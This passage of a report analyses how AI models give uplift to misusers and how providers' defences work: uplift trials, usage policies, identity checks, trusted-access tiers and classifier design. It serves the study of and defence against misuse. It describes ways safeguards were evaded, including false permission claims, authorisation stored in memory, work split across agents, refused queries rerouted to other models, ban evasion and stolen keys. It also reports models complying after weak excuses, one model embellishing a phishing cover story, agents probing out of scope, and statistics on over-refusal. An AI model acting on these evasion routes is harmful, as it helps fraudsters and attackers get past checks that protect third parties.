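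Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what participants had to produce. At a computer, the answer is text or code, so a novice can submit whatever the model writes. In a laboratory, someone has to carry out the advice by hand, and a manual technique may be easier to learn by watching it than by reading about it. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

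The studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer separately, while Hong and colleagues' main measure required success at three tasks, so one very hard task could make a person fail despite progress on the others. In one of these tasks, people with access to models asked for materials sooner but chose the right ones about as often as the control group did, because the models frequently gave wrong details.

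Ordinary tools can also remove the advantage. In one of the computer benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that described the method they needed. The control group scored 58% and the model group 53%, which is statistically similar. (The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help, so this benchmark deserves less weight than the others.)

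These results describe models from 2025, and newer ones are much better. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without AI scored 22%. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview alone scored 57% on what appears to be the same test, where experts averaged 22%. No trial of similar size has yet repeated the laboratory work with models of that generation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement novices could use in the laboratory.

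### Trials in cybersecurity

The AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a similar trial in hacking, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three chains of challenges. Only half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

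In most cases, access to a model made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them enough basic skill and motivation to get started. This is weak evidence for Anthropic's side of its disagreement with Talos about skill, but the competition results favour Talos's side.

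Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so uplift on them was close to zero, and the trial couldn't show whether the models were nearly good enough or far from it. A few months later, the same RAND researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code with the models available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

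This re-test used newer models and also ran them as agents, whereas people in the trial had used theirs as chatbots. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That is plausible, because their prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking and they intervened only when a process got stuck. But the re-test had no novices and no control group, and none of the target systems had a defender who might notice an attack.

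A third study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), tested agents and people together. The researchers recruited 40 people for penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a network with its owner's permission. They paired participants with similar experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours on an identical network. Experts checked and graded each weakness participants reported.

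The people with AI averaged 66 points and those without it averaged 27. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The two groups differed most in how far people got. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found a weakness in the network's internal machines, compared with three of the 20 without it. The highest individual score, however, came from someone who worked without AI.

Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent once without a person. It scored 76, more than the average person with AI, but never got into an internal machine. Judged by score alone, adding a person would seem to make little difference or even lower the result, but the person seems to matter a great deal for getting further into the network. In Anthropic's sample of banned accounts, movement within a network was also the technique that best distinguished high-risk users, so a test that only counts weaknesses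 could miss what a person adds at a particularly dangerous stage. One autonomous run is weak evidence, though, and another run might have got in.

People were much less effective at keeping the agent within the rules. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI tested machines outside the permitted area at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. Four people accounted for most of the 505 violations in the AI group, but violations were still common among the rest.

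### Why a pair can do worse or better than the model

In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices who had access to them, so the novices had better answers available than the ones they submitted. On one molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49%, experts 33% and novices with models 25%.

A person using a model can score lower or higher than the model alone, depending on whether they can tell which answers need changing. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and a novice answers 10%. If the novice replaces one in five of the model's answers, chosen at random, with their own, the pair scores 50% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%). If the novice keeps every correct answer and corrects a quarter of the wrong ones, the pair scores 70% (60% + 0.25 × 40%).

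Novices often can't tell when a model is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83% of participants with access to models tried to check the output, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring would be dangerous in a laboratory where the model is often wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that their novices may have lacked the knowledge to recognise a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question. In their study, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model troubleshoot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that, for these reasons, people with some university training may gain more than novices.

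A model can also build on a person's mistakes. Anthropic had PhD-level biologists develop plans with Claude Mythos Preview, and graders noted cases in which the model elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without challenging it. Expert testers widely felt that the model helped most in subjects they knew least about. One pointed out that people are also worst at spotting errors in those subjects.

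In a separate Anthropic trial, biologists wrote a complex laboratory protocol, and graders checked it for 18 possible errors, each of which would guarantee failure. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, while the model working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 over five runs. With so few attempts, this difference is too small to mean much. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 as a sign of notable capability, and both results were far above that.

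Earlier research had found a similar mixture of gains and losses. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled experiments that compared human-AI combinations with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) summarises the pattern as failure in judgement tasks and success in creation tasks. The pattern partly holds in the trials described here, which all used newer systems. Zhang and colleagues' novices did worse than the models mainly on benchmarks where they had to choose from given answers, and Yu and colleagues' testers did better than the agent at open-ended exploration.

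The one apparent exception in Zhang and colleagues' results is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The researchers take this as a sign that conversation between a person and a model helps on open-ended problems. But some participants had found the questions online, which may explain the difference instead. The researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early for this reason.

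Yu and colleagues' study provides better evidence of what a person can contribute. Its testers intervened 1,131 times, and in nearly half of those cases they told the agent what to do next. The largest share of interventions came after the first break-in, when the agent was trying to get further into the network. When people gave it a direction, it switched to a different line of attack 39% of the time. *CentaurEval* (2025), a programming benchmark that compares people, AI and the two together, found that the strongest participants worked out their approach with the AI instead of just having it carry out instructions.

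### Centaur evaluations and their cost

Some researchers want tests of people and models together to become the normal way to evaluate AI. *UpBench* (2025) traces the term "centaur evaluations" to a 2025 position paper by Haupt and Brynjolfsson, who proposed that people and AI systems solve benchmark tasks together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* also supports joint testing, arguing that testing AI alone against humans alone steers developers towards replacing people. It recommends measuring how much more a person or team can achieve with the AI. For misuse, the equivalent measure is how much more harm someone could do with the AI.

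The main objection to testing people is that it is slow. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to the METR article, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The author doesn't consider the money decisive, because building a leading biology benchmark can cost as much or more. A finished benchmark, however, can test each new model within days. The gap was wider in RAND's case, where the trial took months of work by 157 people and the re-test used less than $20 of computing.

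The METR article proposes continuing to benchmark each release and running large trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the provider could tighten its safeguards. This only works for releases that the provider still controls. If a trial finds a problem six months after an open-weight release, the provider can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

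Smaller trials are faster but harder to interpret. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices used either the company's new model, Beam, or the existing model Kimi K3 to plan a dangerous biological project on paper. The company acknowledges that the sample was small and that no result was statistically significant. Comparing the two models is a reasonable way to measure what Beam's release would add to the help already available. But it is weak support for Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift, since two very helpful models could also score alike. If every developer compared its model only with the latest rival, each could report a small increase while the total help available kept growing.

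Trials also differ in whether safeguards are on. Hong and colleagues switched off the classifiers, which helps to show what the models can do if safeguards fail. Aguirre and colleagues left the models' refusals in place. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-up messages. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of participants with models gave no indication that safeguards had caused them difficulty. Uplift measured with safeguards on depends on both the model's ability and the strength of its refusals, so a jailbreak can increase it without changing the model.

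Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) also showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own. Both biology studies captured some of this risk because participants could switch between several companies' models. A provider that tests only its own model would miss this risk.

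## Usage policies and knowing who the user is

Usage policies govern what particular customers do with a model, whereas capability tests measure what anyone could do with it. A usage policy needs a rule, someone the rule binds, a signal that this person has broken it, and a sanction. In principle, it reaches further than any filter because it covers the user's whole scheme as well as the text. The rental fraudster in the earlier example breaks the policy even if every message he sends to the model is innocent. In practice, the provider can act only on what it notices, and it can usually sanction only an account rather than the person using it.

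### What the rules cover and whom they bind

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including developers, customers who reach Claude through cloud companies, and end users of other firms' products built on Claude. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover all use of the company's services. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers the Google products that refer to it.

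All three companies forbid fraud. OpenAI's policy lists deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation in a single line. Anthropic's more detailed policy forbids phishing, extortion, forged documents and fake personas, as well as using Claude to get round other platforms' rules. A false advertisement that breaks a rental site's terms could therefore break Anthropic's too. Google's policy prohibits fraud, according to Swipe Insight's *Google Updates Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy with Clearer Guidelines* (2024), and Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explains that the 2024 revision explicitly named phishing and malware without adding new rules.

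The rules on cyberattacks depend heavily on the consent of someone outside the conversation. Anthropic forbids users to look for or exploit weaknesses "without authorization of the system owner" but permits the same work with authorization. OpenAI forbids breaching "another's system or property". In both cases, the owner's agreement separates a security test from a crime, and the user's word is usually the model's only evidence of that agreement.

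Anthropic holds users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including actions the agents take through browsers and connected systems, so a user can't excuse a violation by saying the agent chose the method. Google applies its cloud service's acceptable use policy to customers' AI agents. The Google AI Studio terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also require developers to make sure their applications comply with the law.

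OpenAI forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, credit and insurance without human review. Anthropic has a similar rule for high-risk advice and decisions, which requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation, have the authority to change it, and stay responsible for the result. The exceptions include some decisions wholly in the affected person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. Like the approval step in many agents, human review offers little protection when the reviewer is committing fraud.

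### How providers detect violations

OpenAI used to check developers' applications in advance, but in November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register them and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. It has since brought back prior approval for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review. Companies can also learn of misuse from outsiders. Anthropic first identified the account behind the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group.

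AI companies can often prove where customers are more easily than what they intend. Anthropic found a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to route European-made components to Russia through other countries. The manager asked for price quotations, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and Anthropic acknowledges that each request looked mundane by itself. In two other cases, researchers on state-supported programmes used Claude to analyse or redesign toxins. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of that work through by design, because it is mainly meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic closed those accounts because the researchers had reached Claude from regions where the company does not offer service.

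Anthropic can warn users, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts. It does not treat a blocked request as proof of a violation. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it lets users appeal. These penalties matter most to customers who depend on the model. A software company that has built its product on a model could lose its business if the provider cut it off, whereas a fraudster might lose only a month's subscription.

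### Users who come back

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to study changes that help it spread and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer Claude. It banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks that carried the traffic.

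The ban removed some accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The scientists who were its customers continued their research, reaching Claude through services with zero data retention, which do not store conversations for later review. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this change.

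Anthropic forbids people from using a new account to get around a ban, and forbids others from lending them one. But the usual penalty for breaking this rule is another ban, which does little to deter someone who can easily open more accounts. Larger organisations can prepare replacements in advance. Anthropic says Alibaba ran a campaign to collect Claude's answers and use them to train Alibaba's own models. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the campaign's traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to link such accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together.

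Bans still have some value because they interrupt work in progress and force the user to spend time and money on new access. They would deter more if a new account required an identity that was hard to replace.

### Stolen keys and resold access

According to Anthropic, a criminal can sell a stolen API key, use it for computing at someone else's expense, and hide behind it, because the provider attributes the activity to the key's rightful owner. The French-speaking hacktivist who worked for a month on stolen keys could benefit in all three ways. He tracked 42 organisations as targets and gained internal access to at least 14.

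An investigation that follows such an attack back to an account may therefore lead to another victim. Suspending the account stops the attacker from using that key but also cuts off a legitimate business, while waiting to learn more may let the attack continue. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 automatically switched its attacks to victims' keys once it had them. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic stresses that the stolen keys came from customers' systems, not its own.

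Resellers cause a different problem, since one account can serve many people. Anthropic found that a newly created account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application, in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. A reviewer who treated the account as one user would have seen a confusing mix of interests that no single customer had.

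People who reach a model through an intermediary may not know which company's model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Kimi. One of them, whom Anthropic considers likely to have links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a single person. Read literally, Anthropic's policy bound these customers, although they had no reason to look it up. Conversely, another group sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude, but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials.

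Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, and OpenAI's new approval rule covers intermediary companies. Both rules work best on intermediaries that operate openly. For those that don't, Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it.

### What an identity check establishes

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals verify their identity with a physical, government-issued document and may have to take a live selfie. The company does not accept scans, digital identity cards or student cards. Someone who verifies an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside firm, collects and holds the images. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that Anthropic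 introduced the checks for only a "small number of cases".

A successful identity check is good evidence that a real person with that name was present at the time. It makes a ban harder to escape, because a new passport is harder to get than a new email address, and it gives investigators a name if something goes wrong. It can't show whether the person has a flat to let or permission to test a server. The rental fraudster could pass with his own passport, though having to give his name might deter him.

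### Trusted access for security work

Cybersecurity is the field in which providers have gone furthest in tying a model's behaviour to the user's identity. Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, so a model that refuses everyone may leave defenders without help in the middle of an attack. Trusted access programmes try to avoid this by relaxing the safeguards for people the provider has checked.

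OpenAI announced its programme that February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares using two requests. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write code demonstrating a published software flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the code but declined to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group, built a tool for attacking live systems and reported using it to break into a local test service.

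OpenAI trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. Verified users largely gain permission to use abilities GPT-5.5 already has. Some limits still apply to them, including on credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems.

Anthropic reorganised its own programme in October 2026. The table summarises the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

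| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | Checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with paid access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming weaknesses | Identity or business check; target of two days for a decision |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests and development of attack tools | Proof of professional standing, staff background checks; up to 75 users; target of two weeks |
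| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government; up to 25 users |

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference or mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse. Members also need separate approval to use their access to serve clients. Anthropic will approve a service in which the member's staff operate Claude and hand over finished work, but it does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves. This closes off an easy way for one approved firm to resell its access to hundreds of strangers.

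For Red Team Access, Anthropic mostly wants evidence of the applicant's reputation. A company with its own testing team can submit a security certificate or point to a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can check the certificate with its issuer, but for the individual tests it relies much more on the company's word. This is still better than relying on an anonymous user's word, because the company has a name, a contract and a reputation to lose.

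OpenAI also gives its business customers a financial reason to be careful, since it can't watch what happens in their offices. Under the terms of its programme, the customer is responsible for all activity on its approved credentials. If use that breaks the terms leads to a third party's claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual contractual limits on liability. Government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to this are exempt. The customer must also report suspected unauthorised use immediately.

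### The case for verified access to biology

Anthropic argues for a similar arrangement in advanced biology. It blocks a wide range of dual-use biological questions on its strongest generally available models, which makes them less useful to ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, a change in August reduced how often Fable 5 handed biology questions to a weaker model by about 85%. Many of the questions it no longer hands off are about everyday health or education.

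Better filters can avoid blocking people who ask about a blood test, but they can't distinguish between two virologists who ask the same expert question for different reasons. Anthropic concludes from its recent cases that a classifier cannot allow the beneficial uses of such knowledge while preventing the harmful ones, and that "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted user programmes. Anthropic's usage policy now mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program.

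The cases are good evidence that filters are not enough, but they also show that such a programme would have to assess more than identity. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Most could presumably have shown a passport and proof of a university post, so a programme that checked only identity could have admitted them. The chikungunya application raised concern partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute, although the researchers appeared to be civilians.

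Even a user's honest account of their purpose may not be enough to justify giving them access. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If they had applied for trusted access, they could have truthfully answered every question about their intentions. A trusted access programme for biology therefore has to assess institutions as well as people. Anthropic also wants providers to retain data so that they can spot misuse after granting access.

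Judging users by their institution would exclude a lot of harmless research. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science.

### Privacy, exclusion and stolen credentials

When Anthropic introduced its identity checks, some users worried that the company would store their data and use it for other purposes, as TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports. Anthropic says that it does not train models on verification data or copy the images to its own systems, and that Persona may use them only for verification and fraud prevention. Botcrawl's *Claude Now Requires ID Verification Through Persona* objects that this merely changes who holds the most sensitive material. The objection is fair, because a contract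 can limit what Persona does with a passport image but can't undo a theft. The strongest defence of the checks is that they apply in only a few situations, and that defence weakens each time a provider extends them.

Security firms are also concerned that a retained conversation might describe a weakness that has not been fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control.

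The programmes also favour established organisations. An independent researcher can get Defense Access from Anthropic but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. The programmes exclude people in unsupported countries without reviewing their qualifications.

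Independent defenders in supported countries may find it easy to get access. AppSec Santa (2026) published a researcher's account of being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved for the programme that afternoon. Anthropic lets applicants for a higher tier use a lower one while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI expects to broaden access as its checks improve, but none of these measures helps researchers who are refused because of their country.

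Security companies complain that criminals face no comparable restrictions, according to SecurityBrief. It quotes Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a firm with verified access, who says that attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". The month-long campaign on stolen keys supports him. But his point is mainly a reason to admit defenders quickly. It would justify abolishing the checks only if they didn't hinder attackers at all, and GTG-50020's failure to reach the unreleased model suggests that restricted access can keep out a determined group.

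A verified user's account is attractive to thieves because it has a trusted name and weaker safeguards. Anthropic has seen groups target trusted access programmes to reach restricted models. Providers have responded by making credentials harder to steal and quicker to expire. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives 1 October 2026 as the deadline for existing individual members to have a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a sign-in. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that members without a hardware-backed passkey return to ordinary access. As early as 2025, Anthropic was paying outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials.

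Anthropic also requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys for Defense Access. In the case where intruders used a victim's key for about three weeks, this rule would have made the key stop working within seven days, although intruders who were still inside the victim's systems might have taken the next one. Hardware keys are similarly limited, because they protect sign-in but not a computer that an intruder already controls.

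None of these measures stops a verified person who misuses their own access. Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters to apply for Defense Access, and for most of them it is sensible to consider a record of reported flaws. But one suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the bounties were evidence of the attacker's skill but not of their honesty. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time, but it first has to notice what the member is doing.

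## Refusal training and filters on single requests

Refusal training and request filters act on each message a user sends, whether or not the provider has verified the user's identity. Both depend on the text they receive, and the person in a hybrid actor chooses most of that text.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse requests after it has learned to write. In one common method, the model produces several replies to the same request, and people (or another model applying written principles) pick the best one. The best reply is a refusal if the request is harmful and a useful answer if it is harmless. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make replies like the preferred ones more likely.

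A model trained to refuse harmful requests receives one long text containing the system prompt, the conversation so far, any files or tool results, and any notes stored from earlier sessions. It refuses when training has made a refusal the likely continuation of that text, not by looking up the request in a list of forbidden ones. Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, which gives them room to weigh a request but no additional facts about it.

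In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) investigated what triggers refusals. They analysed how three models from 2024 responded to 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They then trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. One classifier used only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of permission. Given one refused and one answered request, it correctly identified the refused one 57% of the time, little better than chance. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning did so 83% of the time.

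Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models reacted to how closely a request resembled harmful material, not to what the user wanted. Someone who wants to remove malware and someone who wants to copy it may both ask how it survives a restart. Their questions are almost identical in meaning, so a model that relies on resemblance will treat them alike.

### How a request filter decides

Anthropic has published details of the filters it developed against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the company's first paper, quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Willison, 2025), training starts from written rules about permitted and restricted content. The developers use these rules to generate artificial examples, then train a classifier on the examples to tell the two kinds of content apart. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new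 examples.

The first version used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Testers got past it by making the request and the answer each look harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It checks the request first, then the answer in batches as the model writes it.

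Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so the final system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers that the model has already produced internally while writing. At each token (a word or part of a word), the basic probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of internal numbers, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful. During training, the researchers average the scores over a run of neighbouring tokens before this conversion, so that one odd word can't cause a whole answer to be classified as harmful.

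If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a second stage makes the final decision using a probe and a separate language-model classifier. Since the first stage only passes exchanges on, the developers can make it very sensitive without annoying users. In an earlier two-stage version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

Finally, the system blocks an exchange if its score reaches a threshold set by the developers. A lower threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones. On real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic says the final system requires about 1% more computation, down from 23%.

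Filters like this are hard to beat on the content they cover. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and none found a single method that got answers to all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Expert testers did completely beat an earlier two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two methods that worked on the first version cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. This would be a problem for a novice who can't recognise a wrong answer, although Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

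These tests measure how well the filter recognises forbidden content. They don't measure whether it can recognise a forbidden purpose behind ordinary content.

### False context and missing context

Neither safeguard has direct evidence of why a person wants an answer, what they have already done elsewhere, or what they will do with the result. A user can exploit this by saying something false or by leaving out something true. A model can ask for proof of a false claim, but when the user leaves something out, there is no claim to ask about. The rental fraudster never has to say that he owns the flat, because a request for a friendly advertisement already implies it.

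Anthropic found both approaches among its 2026 cases. The developers of the platform for virologists described their rerouting code to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals. In the dating-app network, no single exchange revealed the deception. A weapons group in northern Yemen hid the purpose of its guidance software and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong.

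In the logs that Talos recovered, users often got models to comply just by claiming permission. They said they owned the equipment or were taking part in a hacking competition or bug bounty, and the models did not check. One user stored a general authorisation in the model's memory, so every later session started with that claim in place.

The model helped the operator of the bulk-mail platform build his false context. It first objected that the recipients had never signed up with the company named in the emails, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". He replied only that they were his own former users. The model then withdrew its ethical objection and made his claim more believable by suggesting that the names of other companies on his address files were just labels chosen by his staff. He had never said so, and the files contradicted it.

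A refusal can also come too late. One user asked for a tool to test a home network's defences against floods of traffic, and the model built it. Later messages mentioned Android televisions, and the user already seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model then objected repeatedly, but the user already had the basic tool. Waiting for clearer evidence is reasonable when a request is ambiguous, but a later refusal can't take back the help already given.

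Splitting up the work can prevent the evidence from accumulating at all. The Hephaestus framework gave each agent a narrow, neutrally described task, and no agent had the full objective. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

Talos concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection", which is fair for most of the operations it describes, but its logs also contain sensible refusals. Models asked for written authorisation before testing a company's systems. One agreed to confirm certain flaws by reading data but would not change anything on a live system. Another declined to make a form for stealing employees' passwords, though the same user got help with other attacks by saying the server was his own.

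Asking users for documents has limits too. In the logs, an apparently honest researcher gave the model a file listing the systems a bug bounty allowed him to test, the systems it excluded, and the payment for each type of flaw. The model was right to cooperate, but a dishonest user could have typed the same file. A model needs some way to check a document with the organisation that supposedly issued it.

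Campbell and colleagues found that models refused more often, not less, when a request included a claim of permission. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. Part of this gap could arise because people mention permission when they ask for something sensitive. But when the researchers removed the claims from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the claims themselves seem to have made the models more likely to refuse.

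The difference from Talos's findings probably comes from the models and the setting. Campbell and colleagues looked at single exchanges with models from 2024, while many of Talos's users worked with coding agents through long sessions and could repeat a claim until it worked. In both settings, the models could not verify a claim of permission, so an honest user and a liar who type the same words will get the same treatment, whether the claim makes a model more or less likely to comply.

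### Why a filter can't settle expert biology

Anthropic's biology cases show how much a filter's success depends on the area it covers. The filters worked in two of the five cases. In one, they blocked every exchange connected with the chikungunya grant application. In the other, a researcher in an unsupported region spent several weeks and thousands of messages on work with bird flu, but the filters kept that work off the stronger models. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models.

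Anthropic estimates that these models gave the bird flu researcher mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. This is the company's judgement of its own product, though it fits what Anthropic knows about the two models' abilities. A filter that blocks requests doesn't necessarily stop the project behind them. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude later helped edit documents from the project that described the work in less alarming terms.

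The other three cases, the poxvirus grant application and the two toxin projects, fell largely outside what the filter was designed to block. The work was advanced and could have contributed to medicines as well as weapons.

Anthropic claims that a filter can't separate beneficial from harmful requests of this kind, and this follows from how filters work. Two researchers who send the same text get the same score, and better training won't change that, because the fact that distinguishes them isn't in the text.

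Filters work reasonably well on questions about known weapons, even though they don't detect intent. Few honest people need detailed instructions for a known weapon, so a provider can block everyone who asks and refuse few legitimate requests. In expert research, many honest people need the dangerous knowledge, so blocking everyone would also block work on vaccines and treatments.

The argument is strongest when the two texts are identical, but real conversations often contain clues about intent. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the identities of the agents vague in progress reports. Anthropic says that exchanges which look harmless separately can contain clear warning signs when investigators read them together. But such clues are uncertain, because scientists may have innocent reasons for being vague, such as protecting unpublished results. So the defensible version of Anthropic's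 claim is that a filter can't identify intent from one exchange reliably enough to decide who should have expert help.

### The refused campaign against Japan's prime minister

Even a correct refusal may not prevent the harm, because the user can move to another model, open another account or have people do the work. This is called displacement. The value of a refusal therefore depends on what the user does next:

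harm prevented = harm with the model's help − harm by the user's next-best route

The refusal prevents all of the harm if the user gives up, since the last term is then zero, but almost none if an equally good substitute is available.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan had six parts, including negative comments about her, complaints from fake foreign residents, and accusations of far-right links. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The status report covered five of the six parts.

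OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on several platforms, alongside memes that matched the plan. None of these posts seemed to come from OpenAI's models. The user's other reports mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese open-weight models running on the operation's own machines, so the operation had many ways to replace one chatbot.

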